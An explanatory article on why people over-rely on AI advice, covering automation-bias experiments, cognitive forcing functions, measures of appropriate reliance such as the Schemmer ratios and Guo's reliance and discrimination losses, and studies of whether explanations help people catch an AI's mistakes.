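# Cognitive forcing functions and user-centred explanations in AI-assisted decisions

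## What goes wrong when people take advice from an AI?

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system makes a recommendation and a person makes the decision. For example, a loan officer may consider a model's recommendation before approving or refusing a loan, and a doctor may read a scan with the help of software. This relies on the person to catch the system's mistakes, but experiments since the 1990s have found that people often miss them. Researchers have worked mainly on two remedies. One is to attach an explanation designed for the person using the recommendation rather than for the engineer who built the model. The other is the cognitive forcing function, a step in the decision process that interrupts quick judgement and prompts analysis, for instance by making the person commit to an answer before seeing the recommendation.

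A recommendation is right or wrong, and the person accepts or rejects it. That gives four outcomes:

| | The person accepts the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| The advice is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) lay out the outcomes this way in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, and they describe overreliance as the more common of the two errors in experiments on AI advice.

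Appropriate reliance means deciding case by case whether to accept the AI's advice, and general scepticism will not produce it. Suppose a model is right about 80 loans in 100. An officer who accepts every recommendation also gets 80 right. An officer who rejects 20 at random will, on average, reject 16 good recommendations and 4 bad ones, and end up with 68 right. To do better than the model, the officer has to reject more wrong recommendations than right ones, which requires some way of telling them apart.

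A loan officer and an AI model reach complementary performance when together they get more loans right than either would alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that experiments find little evidence of this. People with an AI usually do better than people without one, but in many of these experiments the AI is more accurate than the person, and the pair would have scored higher if the person had accepted all of the AI's advice.

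### Kinds of explanation

Designers hoped that an explanation would supply the missing means of telling good advice from bad. Explanations come in several forms. Take a woman who asks a bank for €15,000 to refit her café, and a model that recommends refusal. Next to the recommendation, the loan officer might see any of these:

- A feature-based explanation lists or highlights the inputs that weighed most in the model's output. Her existing debts and a missed payment last year counted towards refusal, and her steady income counted towards approval.
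- An example-based explanation shows past cases that resemble this one: four small-business owners with similar debts and income, three of whom defaulted.
- A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. With €4,000 less debt, the model would have recommended approval.
- A confidence score estimates how likely the recommendation is to be correct, say 72%. It gives no reasons at all, but it often appears in experiments alongside the other forms.
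- A written rationale puts reasons into sentences: "Her debts already take up much of her income, and last year's missed payment suggests that a further instalment would strain it." A person or a language model may write it, and nothing in its form guarantees that these reasons produced the recommendation.

The forms differ in how much they give the officer to check. She can look up the missed payment in the file and ask whether the four past borrowers resemble this one, but a figure of 72% gives her nothing to check about the individual case.

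### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions and disregard contradictory information. Research on it predates today's AI. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, specialists in aviation safety described it first, and researchers later documented it in software that supports clinical decisions. The psychologist Linda Skitka ran one of the early research programmes, working with Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, covers five studies, including scenarios set in an aircraft, a car and a nuclear power plant.

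She distinguishes two kinds of error. A commission error happens when someone follows an automated instruction without checking it or despite contradictory information, which the table above calls overreliance. An omission error happens when the system fails to detect a problem and the person misses it too, because they take the absence of an alarm to mean that nothing is wrong. The table doesn't include omission errors because the system gives no advice in those cases.

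In the first of the five studies, 80 students each flew eight simulated flights on a desktop computer. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced events and gave instructions. The experimenters told this half that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

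Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, even though instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted them, and only one student followed none. Yet the group with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7, so an overall average can easily hide what happens when the machine fails.

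Too much trust doesn't explain these errors very well, because the students underestimated the aid's reliability. They guessed that it was about 82% reliable when the true figure was 94%, so they followed it against the gauges while believing that it was wrong nearly one time in five. Skitka considers two other explanations: people may not look at the remaining information once they have the aid's advice, or they may look and give it less weight. This difference matters for design because making people stop and look could fix the first problem but not the second.

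*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports a similar pattern in an experiment with prescribing software. Compared with no decision support, correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect decision support raised them by 86.6%.

### Quick and slow thinking

Most work on cognitive forcing functions explains overreliance through dual-process theory, which Daniel Kahneman made famous. The theory divides thought into two kinds. System 1 is fast, automatic and intuitive, and relies on heuristics, which are rules of thumb that give a good enough answer with little effort. System 2 is slow, deliberate and analytical. A standard illustration is the Cognitive Reflection Test puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The intuitive answer is that the ball costs ten cents, but working through the problem shows that it costs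 five.

On this account, "the computer is usually right" is a heuristic, and a person who accepts a recommendation on that basis doesn't analyse the case. Some psychologists criticise the two-way division, as Shaw and Nave (2026) acknowledge in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain overreliance differently. In their account, people weigh, perhaps without noticing, the effort of checking against what a correct answer is worth to them, and accept the advice unchecked when checking isn't worth the effort. The two accounts overlap a good deal but differ on whether people need an interruption or an easier way to check.

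People also differ in how readily they turn to slow thinking. Need for cognition, a personality trait that John Cacioppo and Richard Petty described in 1982, is the degree to which someone enjoys effortful thinking. Psychologists measure it with a short questionnaire.

Shaw and Nave studied the trait and the puzzles together. In the first of their three experiments, 359 people answered seven puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem in a university laboratory. About two thirds could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on the rest. People without the chatbot got 45.8% right. Those with access got 71.0% right on the puzzles where its answer was correct and 31.5% where it was wrong. When people consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer about four times in five.

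Participants with a higher need for cognition did better on the items with wrong advice, and they consulted the chatbot less. But among those who did consult it, the trait did not reliably affect whether they adopted its answer. The protection may therefore have come largely from not asking, in which case it would help little where a system gives advice unasked.

### Losing "I don't know"

The four outcomes don't include declining to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro focused on that option in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (July 2026). Their five experiments, with 3,132 participants recruited online through Prolific, used six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always say that they didn't know.

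The team picked details too minor to appear in much online text, so that a language model would tend to invent an answer. The model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of them wrong. The team wanted to avoid an ambiguity in most research on reliance. Deferring to good advice is sensible, so when advice is mostly right, it is hard to tell whether someone who follows it has stopped thinking or made a reasonable choice.

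In the first experiment (314 people), participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for those who could ask the model. About a tenth of the live requests to the model failed, so the team repeated the experiment with 310 new people and stored answers from the same model. This time, participants without AI declined 44% of the questions, compared with 3% for those with access to the model's answers.

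The other three experiments added a financial incentive for half of the participants, who earned $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. In Studies 2 and 3, people chose whether to see the advice. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically beside every question, much like the AI summaries that search engines now place above their results.

| | "I don't know", without AI → with AI | Correct answers, without AI → with AI |
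|---|---|---|
| Study 2 (812 people), no money | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| Study 2, money | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| Study 3 (843 people), no money | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| Study 3, money | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| Study 4 (853 people), no money | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| Study 4, money | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

Pooled over the conditions without money, correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% with the advice. If the advice had only replaced "I don't know" with wrong answers, the share of correct answers would not have changed. Some people who would have got the colour of the turtle right on their own must have given the model's answer instead. In Study 4 without money, wrong answers rose from about 38% to about 92% of all responses (calculated by subtraction).

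Only Study 2 measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without money at stake, confidence averaged 29.6 for people working alone and 75.9 for people with access to the AI. If the scale is read as a probability, average confidence roughly matched accuracy for people working alone, who were correct 28% of the time, but far exceeded it for people with the AI, who were correct 10% of the time.

Paying people for accuracy helped somewhat. It reduced requests for advice from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six in Study 2, and from 5.27 to 4.53 in Study 3. In all three studies it raised the share of correct answers among people with AI advice, though paid participants with advice still did worse than unpaid participants without it. Payment increased "I don't know" answers modestly or not at all, and by about as much with the AI as without. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted a larger increase without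 the AI. The payments were small, at most 60 cents over the six questions, so larger ones might do more. Shaw and Nave likewise found that people followed wrong advice less often, but still followed it, when they were paid and given feedback after each item.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. A simpler explanation, consistent with their confidence data, is that the threshold stayed the same while confidence rose above it. Under the payment rule, answering earns money on average only if the chance of being right is above one half. Paid participants with AI access reported an average confidence of 73.5, so by their own estimates most of them were right to answer. The experiments cannot distinguish between the two explanations, and the paper leaves the mechanism open.

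The paper also claims that its design rules out sensible delegation to a reliable tool, which seems a little too strong. The tool was unreliable on these questions, but participants had no obvious way to know that, and someone whose chatbot has been right about films before has some reason to believe it again. The design does show how people behave when the advice is wrong and they have little to check it against.

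The paper does not measure how often AI advice is wrong in ordinary use. IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain*, an article based on an interview with Capraro, also notes this limit and adds that the paper has not yet been peer reviewed. When the team tried the six questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the hardest one but often answered the others correctly. Nobody has yet tested whether "I don't know" answers decline as much when the advice is usually correct.

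Whether access to an AI helps or harms on balance depends on how often the AI is wrong. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by about 14 when it was wrong. If those two effects held at any error rate, which is doubtful, access would improve overall accuracy as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. That calculation assumes every mistake is equally serious, an assumption a loan officer or a doctor could not make.

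## How is appropriate reliance measured?

Researchers testing whether an interface improves reliance can most easily measure how much people say they trust the AI, how often they agree with it, and how many of their final answers are correct. Any of these can rise without people getting better at rejecting bad advice.

### Trust and agreement

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and one can change without the other. The students in Skitka's flight simulator underestimated their aid's reliability but still followed most of its wrong instructions. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people may also trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust questionnaire accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often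 people followed the AI's recommendation (a correlation of 0.425). Even if the scores predicted this rate more closely, they wouldn't measure whether reliance was appropriate, because a person who follows every recommendation also follows the wrong ones.

The rate at which people agree with a model doesn't measure appropriate reliance, because it doesn't distinguish good advice from bad. Two loan officers who each overrule 20 of a model's 100 recommendations have the same agreement rate, even if one rejects only bad advice and the other rejects only good advice. Some researchers report how often people change their answer after seeing the advice, but that figure combines changes for the better with changes for the worse.

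Scoring cases with right advice separately from cases with wrong advice helps show whether reliance is appropriate. Agreement with right advice is the share of right recommendations that people accept. The error recovery rate is the share of cases with wrong advice in which people still give the right answer. A single pooled score can mislead because the AI is usually right more often than wrong, so cases with right advice dominate the average.

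*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice from AI that combines several types of input. Adding written explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference well within chance. The overall gain must therefore have come from people accepting more of the right advice.

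### Starting from the person's own answer

Someone who gives the same wrong answer as the AI might have given it anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, addressed this by comparing each final answer with one that the person gave before seeing any advice. They proposed two ratios, which cover only the cases where either the person or the AI was right at the start, but not both:

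- Relative AI reliance: of the cases with a wrong first answer and right advice, the share in which the person switches to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases with a right first answer and wrong advice, the share in which the person holds firm.

Both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each.

Suppose two loan officers, Maria and Tom, assess the same 100 applications. Each officer decides whether to approve or refuse an application, sees the model's recommendation, and then makes a final decision. Their first decisions are identical, and 60 of them are correct.

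| Who was right at the start | Applications | Maria's right final decisions | Tom's right final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both the officer and the model | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only the model | 30 | 24 | 20 |
| Only the officer | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 78 | 78 |

Maria and Tom both improve by 18 applications with the model's help, and both would have done slightly better by copying it. Their other scores differ:

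| Measure | Maria | Tom | Copying the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 78% | 78% | 80% |
| Overall agreement with the model | 90% | 82% | 100% |
| Agreement with right advice | 92.5% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Error recovery rate | 20% | 40% | 0% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 |

Maria gives up a right answer in six cases and keeps a wrong one in six. Tom gives up a right answer in two cases and keeps a wrong one in ten. If a new interface made officers like Maria behave like Tom, it would replace four cases of overreliance with four of underreliance. Accuracy would not change, so a researcher who measured only accuracy would conclude that the interface had no effect.

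The ratios need to be read together. Someone who switches in a random 70% of disagreements will score about 0.7 on relative AI reliance and 0.3 on relative self-reliance. Random switching at any other rate also gives ratios that add up to 1, so only a total above 1 suggests that the person can tell good advice from bad. Maria's ratios add up to 1.2 and Tom's to 1.47.

In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment with 200 participants, feature-based explanations raised relative AI reliance but did not significantly change relative self-reliance. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, take this to mean that the explanations helped people only to identify and accept right advice. People could also have accepted more right advice because they became more willing to switch, whether or not the advice was right. That alone should have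 lowered relative self-reliance too, though a small fall could easily go undetected.

### Relying too much, or in the wrong cases?

The ratios classify each decision by how it turned out. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this treats a close call and an obvious mistake alike. If a recommendation has a 90% chance of being right and nothing in the file suggests otherwise, a loan officer who follows it has decided well even if the borrower later defaults. A score based on outcomes still counts the decision as an error.

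They also point to a contradiction in how researchers interpret their results. If people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little. Yet when researchers examine the errors, they often find that most came from accepting bad advice, which looks like relying on the AI too much.

Guo and colleagues propose comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information, draws the correct conclusions from it, and chooses between the person's first answer and the AI's. The comparison uses four scores:

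- The baseline is the better of two blanket policies: always keeping the first answer or always following the AI.
- The benchmark is what the ideal decision-maker would score by choosing case by case.
- The constrained benchmark is what she would score if she had to side with the AI in as many disagreements as the real person did, but could choose which ones.
- The actual score is what the real person achieved.

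Reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark, and it comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss, the gap between the constrained benchmark and the actual score, comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the distance from baseline to benchmark, which is the most that collaboration could add.

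Maria and Tom each disagree with the model on 40 applications. Always following the model gives the baseline of 80 correct decisions. The benchmark would be 90 if the files always contained enough information to show who was right, because the person and the model both got the other ten applications wrong.

| | Maria | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Sides with the model in disagreements | 30 of 40 | 22 of 40 |
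| Benchmark | 90 | 90 |
| Constrained benchmark | 90 | 82 |
| Actual score | 78 | 78 |
| Reliance loss | 0 | 8 |
| Discrimination loss | 12 | 4 |

Maria sides with the model exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker would, though she looked overreliant because she gave up six of her ten right answers. She loses all 12 applications by siding with the model in the wrong cases. Tom loses eight because he sides with it too rarely. Telling Tom that the model is more accurate than he is might help him. Maria already follows the model often enough, so she needs something that shows her which recommendations to doubt.

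The benchmark of 90 assumes that the file always shows who is right. Real files don't, so some of Maria's loss may be unavoidable. Guo and colleagues faced the same problem with real data in which every case was a different text. They calculated an upper limit on the ideal decision-maker's score by assuming that this person could foresee the known outcomes, and a lower limit by grouping similar cases. They report that their conclusions held.

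They applied the method to an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which online participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants. Participants followed it somewhat too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. Explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss.

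Their reanalysis of a study by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan showed that no interface could have produced much complementary performance in that experiment. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and the AI was so much better at this that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from also having the human answers. People who saw the AI's accuracy still had a smaller discrimination loss than people who saw a heatmap of important words, and a similar reliance loss.

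Separating the losses also helps when evaluating interventions that slow people down. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes an earlier experiment that tested three interventions on users of language models. All three reduced overreliance in at least some configurations, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance. The summary adds that such interventions can change how much people rely on advice in general without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

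### Counting the same evidence twice

When an AI agrees with someone, it may not be adding any new information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a physician who doesn't realise that the AI's recommendation already takes account of key test results. If she has read the same results, she will count them twice, a mistake known as correlation neglect.

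Counting the same evidence twice can raise confidence a good deal. Suppose a physician starts from even odds and the test results make her 70% sure of a diagnosis. The AI has seen only those results and is also 70% sure, so she should stay at 70%. If she treats the AI as an independent source, her confidence rises to about 84% under Bayes' rule.

The same group, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), turned this idea into a way of measuring reliance in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). They treat evidence as a collection of cues and describe each pairing of a person and an AI by four quantities. Capability measures how informative the person's cues and the AI's cues each are. Overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. Awareness, from 0 to 1, measures how much the person allows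 for that overlap. Trust is a multiplier on the weight the person gives the AI's evidence, and its rational value is 1.

A person with full awareness and a trust of 1 never does worse with the AI than without it. Someone with no awareness multiplies the AI's evidence by her trust and adds it to her own, as if the two were unrelated. Depending on capability and overlap, the best result then comes from the two together, from her alone, or from the AI alone.

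The user would be more accurate without the AI if the AI is weak enough and the overlap between her evidence and the AI's is greater than 1 minus half her trust in it. At a trust of 1, the overlap must be greater than 0.5, and if it is 0.9, any AI with less than 0.8 of her capability lowers her accuracy. Making a very weak AI stronger can lower her accuracy further, because it gives her more shared evidence to count twice.

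However, double counting affects accuracy much less than confidence, at least for a person who is right 76% of the time when deciding alone, with an overlap of 0.9 and a trust of 1. At these settings, the paper's formula gives a worst-case accuracy of about 75%.

Kong and colleagues tested the model on ChatBench, an existing dataset in which paid online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Workers gave an answer, saw one from GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and could then revise their own. The team analysed 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% with the AI's help. Workers with GPT-4o reached 85.1%, while GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%. Workers with Llama scored 79.5% and Llama alone scored 78.7%, a difference too small to show which did better.

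The workers' main problem was that they trusted the AI too little, giving its evidence about a quarter of the rational weight. The data also ruled out that they ignored overlap completely. The estimated overlap was low, at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, far below the level at which the model predicts harm. ChatBench therefore provides little evidence of how much damage double counting does in practice.

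Part of the apparent undertrust may come from workers not knowing how reliable the model was on each question. The team measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often the model answered a question correctly in up to 50 attempts, but workers saw only one response.

Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026) reported that adjusting trust raised joint performance by 2.6 percentage points. That figure comes from a simulation in which Kong and colleagues replaced the workers' choices with a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right. The rule chose GPT-4o's answer in about 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers. With Llama, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. The team attributes this to the workers' ability to read Llama's response and judge its reasoning, which the rule could not do.

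### The price of asking for a first answer

Schemmer and colleagues' ratios require an unaided first answer to every case, so researchers who report them have to use a sequential protocol, in which people answer, see the advice and may then revise. In a simultaneous protocol, the advice appears with the case.

A sequential protocol is a decide-first design, which is a cognitive forcing function. Measuring reliance this way may change how much people rely on the advice, since they may defend an answer they have committed to. This could make them look less overreliant than they would be with a product that shows its advice immediately, and it may have contributed to the undertrust in ChatBench. The ratios also can't show whether a decide-first design works better than simultaneous advice, because people in the simultaneous group give no first answer.

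Researchers can still compare the two protocols on final accuracy, agreement with correct advice and the error recovery rate. They can also have a separate group answer without the AI. Comparing the groups gives a good estimate of the advice's net effect on the number of correct answers, but it doesn't identify which answers the advice changed.

Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked online participants to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's assessment with the question, while others made their own prediction first. The study found no clear difference between the groups in accuracy or in the rates of false positives and false negatives. Guo and colleagues think this conclusion should be re-examined, because in their reanalysis the baselines and benchmarks differed between the two groups. Similar raw scores can therefore represent different shares of what was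 achievable.

### What researchers measure in practice

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 peer-reviewed experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, and found three competing views of the term. Ten experiments took the traditional view, which is based only on the advice and the final answer. Ten took the appropriateness view, which uses Schemmer and colleagues' ratios. Two took the dominance view of Federico Cabitza and colleagues, which concerns whether the technology's influence on the person is beneficial or harmful.

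The views give different names to the same behaviour:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial underreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
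| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not counted | Detrimental underreliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

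Under the traditional view, Maria overrelies in 16 cases, including ten in which her first answer was also wrong. The appropriateness view excludes those ten. Under the dominance view, "overreliance" means any switch to the AI's answer, so it can be beneficial.

Cabitza and colleagues measure automation bias with an odds ratio. They divide the odds of abandoning a right answer for wrong advice by the odds of keeping a right answer against wrong advice, both calculated over all cases. A result above 1 means the AI's influence is harmful on this measure. Maria scores about 1.5 and Tom about 0.2.

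Sixteen experiments in the review reported final accuracy, the most common measure. Thirteen measured overreliance, but only eight measured underreliance. If an experiment measured only overreliance, a change from Maria's behaviour to Tom's would look like a clear success. Twenty of the 22 experiments used a sequential protocol and four used a simultaneous one, including some that used both.

The review lists seven positive results for interventions, five negative and six with no explicit effect. The positive results include cognitive forcing and second opinions. Those with no explicit effect include feature-based explanations, example-based explanations and displays of the AI's uncertainty. These counts are only a rough guide, because the experiments used different measures and the negative group includes task difficulty and domain knowledge, which are circumstances of a decision rather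 than interventions.

Twenty of the experiments used novices, and seven simulated the AI. Most also used classification tasks with a fixed right answer, which every measure here requires. Raees and Papangelis note that generative AI output often has no single right answer, and that researchers have barely begun to work out how to measure reliance on it.

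## Do explanations help people notice the AI's mistakes?

Designers expected explanations to expose an AI's faulty reasoning. If a loan officer sees that a model recommends refusing a loan mainly because of a missed payment, but the file shows that the bank misplaced that payment, she can overrule the model. Sound reasons should also make her more willing to accept sound advice, so explanations should reduce both overreliance and underreliance.

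Early experiments seemed to confirm this, because people who got advice with explanations made better decisions than people working alone. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that the AI in these experiments was nearly always much better at the task than the participants. In one experiment, people alone identified fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time, people with the AI's help 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%. When the AI is that much better, people can raise their scores just by following it more often, so a fairer test needs an AI that is no better than the people it advises.

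### Explaining one recommendation at a time

Bansal and colleagues ran a test of this kind with 1,626 workers in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. About 100 per condition remained after screening. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered the law school admission questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. The AI was RoBERTa, a language model that predates today's chatbots. It got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions right, close to what people had scored alone in pilot tests.

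Everyone who had the AI saw its answer and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. The explanations highlighted the words in a review that most influenced the model's output, or gave an argument of one or two sentences for a law question. Participants learned after each answer whether they were right. Those judging reviews earned a bonus if they got more than 90% right, which they could not do by copying the AI.

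People working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but the explanations did not contribute to this improvement. In the beer task, people working alone got 82% right. They got 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88% when highlights were added. In all three tasks, no form of explanation improved accuracy significantly over showing just the answer and confidence score.

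With the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. With the book reviews, however, people did about 5% better with highlights than without when the AI was wrong. But most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people judged correctly on their own, and 30% of the book-review participants whose comments the team analysed said they had mostly ignored the AI.

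The team also tried a less one-sided explanation, which highlighted evidence for the opposite answer too when the model's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not improve. One possible reason is that they still had to work out which of the low-confidence judgments were wrong. The 25 low-confidence reviews in each set included seven of the AI's eight mistakes, but also 18 reviews that the AI had judged correctly.

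Better-written explanations did not help either. For the beer reviews, one of the researchers picked out the most convincing phrases by hand. 53% of participants found these explanations useful, compared with 38% for the machine's highlights, but participants were no more accurate with them. For the law questions, the team condensed a preparation book's explanations of the right answers, then wrote arguments for the wrong answers in the same tone and at the same length, so wrong recommendations came with explanations as polished as those for right ones.

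Few people seem to have used the explanations as a check. The team analysed written comments from a sample of participants, and 42% of those who had seen explanations mentioned using them. Only 5% described using them to test the AI's reasoning. One of them wrote that "Marvin", the AI's name on the screen, "focuses on the wrong points at times". Others used the highlights to skim the reviews faster.

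All these participants saw the AI's answer along with the question, so nobody knows what each would have answered alone. Casolin and colleagues avoided this problem with a decide-first design. Their 274 participants, about half psychology undergraduates, named the bird species in 12 photographs using a reference picture for each species. They then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. The AI was right on seven of the 12 photographs.

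A control group saw only the suggestion. The second group also saw highlights on the parts of the photograph that most influenced the model, the third saw the two most similar photographs from the model's training data, and the fourth saw those similar photographs with the highlights added.

| | Final accuracy | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion alone | 66.9% | 0.41 | 0.89 |
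| With highlights | 65.5% | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| With similar photographs | 65.4% | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| With both | 63.4% | 0.50 | 0.73 |

Casolin and colleagues found that no style of explanation improved any form of reliance compared with the suggestion alone. People who saw similar photographs, with or without highlights, were significantly more likely than the control group to abandon a right answer for a wrong suggestion. The two ratios add up to 1.30 for the control group and 1.28 for the group with similar photographs. By that rough measure, the photographs made people more willing to switch but no better at choosing when to.

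Understanding the AI better did not protect participants from its mistakes. In a second part of the experiment, they predicted what the AI would say about four new photographs. When the AI was wrong and both similar photographs showed the species it had suggested, people who saw those photographs predicted its answer about 34 percentage points more often than people who saw only highlights. But the groups with similar photographs had also been the most likely to give up a right answer for a wrong suggestion.

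These results need some caution because the analysis was exploratory and the AI was wrong on only five photographs, so each person's relative self-reliance rests on five cases at most. Earlier comparisons of the two styles also disagree. According to Casolin and colleagues, Humer's team found that examples helped people identify wrong advice in an image task, while Wang and Yin found that feature-based explanations, but not examples, helped people accept right predictions and reject wrong ones.

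### Showing the whole model

Highlights and examples show only a little of how a model works. Some models are simple enough to show in full, so there is no doubt that the explanation is accurate. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested such a model with 3,800 Mechanical Turk workers.

Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York using a linear regression, a model that multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results. The simplest version used two inputs, with weights of $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and another used eight. Some people saw the weights, which made the model "clear", and others saw only the predicted price. The predictions were the same in every condition, so any difference in behaviour came from how the model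 was presented.

Most of the apartments were ordinary, but the last ones were traps, such as an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model valued the second and third bathrooms at a combined $700,000 and set the price far too high.

People who saw the clear two-input model were the best at predicting its output. But on the ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box, although everyone would have done better, on average, by simply accepting its estimates. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the weights corrected the model less than people who could not. The later experiments looked for the reason:

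| Experiment | Participants | What was new | Did people correct the clear model less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high, closer to the US median | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment before they met the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the participants got a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no clear difference with it |

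Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected two causes. In the first two experiments, participants had to guess the model's output before giving their own price, and the guess stayed on the screen. People who understood the model well guessed high, which may have raised their own estimates. The display of weights may also have distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. The harm remained when the fourth experiment removed the guessing step, which suggests that distraction was the likelier cause. People corrected the model more when the researchers warned them that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take this into account.

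The researchers already knew where the model would fail when they wrote that warning. In real use, something would have to detect unusual cases automatically, and the researchers suggest using a second model. They designed the cases meant to mislead participants by reading the model's weights, which showed that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. Transparency therefore helped people find the flaw when they were examining the model, but not when they were busy pricing an apartment.

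Bansal and colleagues mention a similar success in medicine, where experts also inspected a model as a whole. The experts became suspicious of a transparent model of pneumonia risk because it treated a history of asthma as lowering the risk of death.

### What the pooled results show

Max Schemmer, who later proposed the two reliance ratios, led *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), which combined the results of multiple experiments. People who got AI advice with explanations outperformed people working without AI, but not people who got the same kind of advice without explanations. The benefit therefore seems to have come from the advice.

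Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two working alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference to how well the pair did relative to the better of the two. Comparing results across experiments gives weaker evidence than a single controlled experiment, because studies with explanations may also differ from the others in their tasks and models.

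Raees and Papangelis, whose review does not pool results, likewise list no explicit effect for feature-based or example-based explanations. They do list a positive effect for deductive explanations, which apply a general rule to the case at hand.

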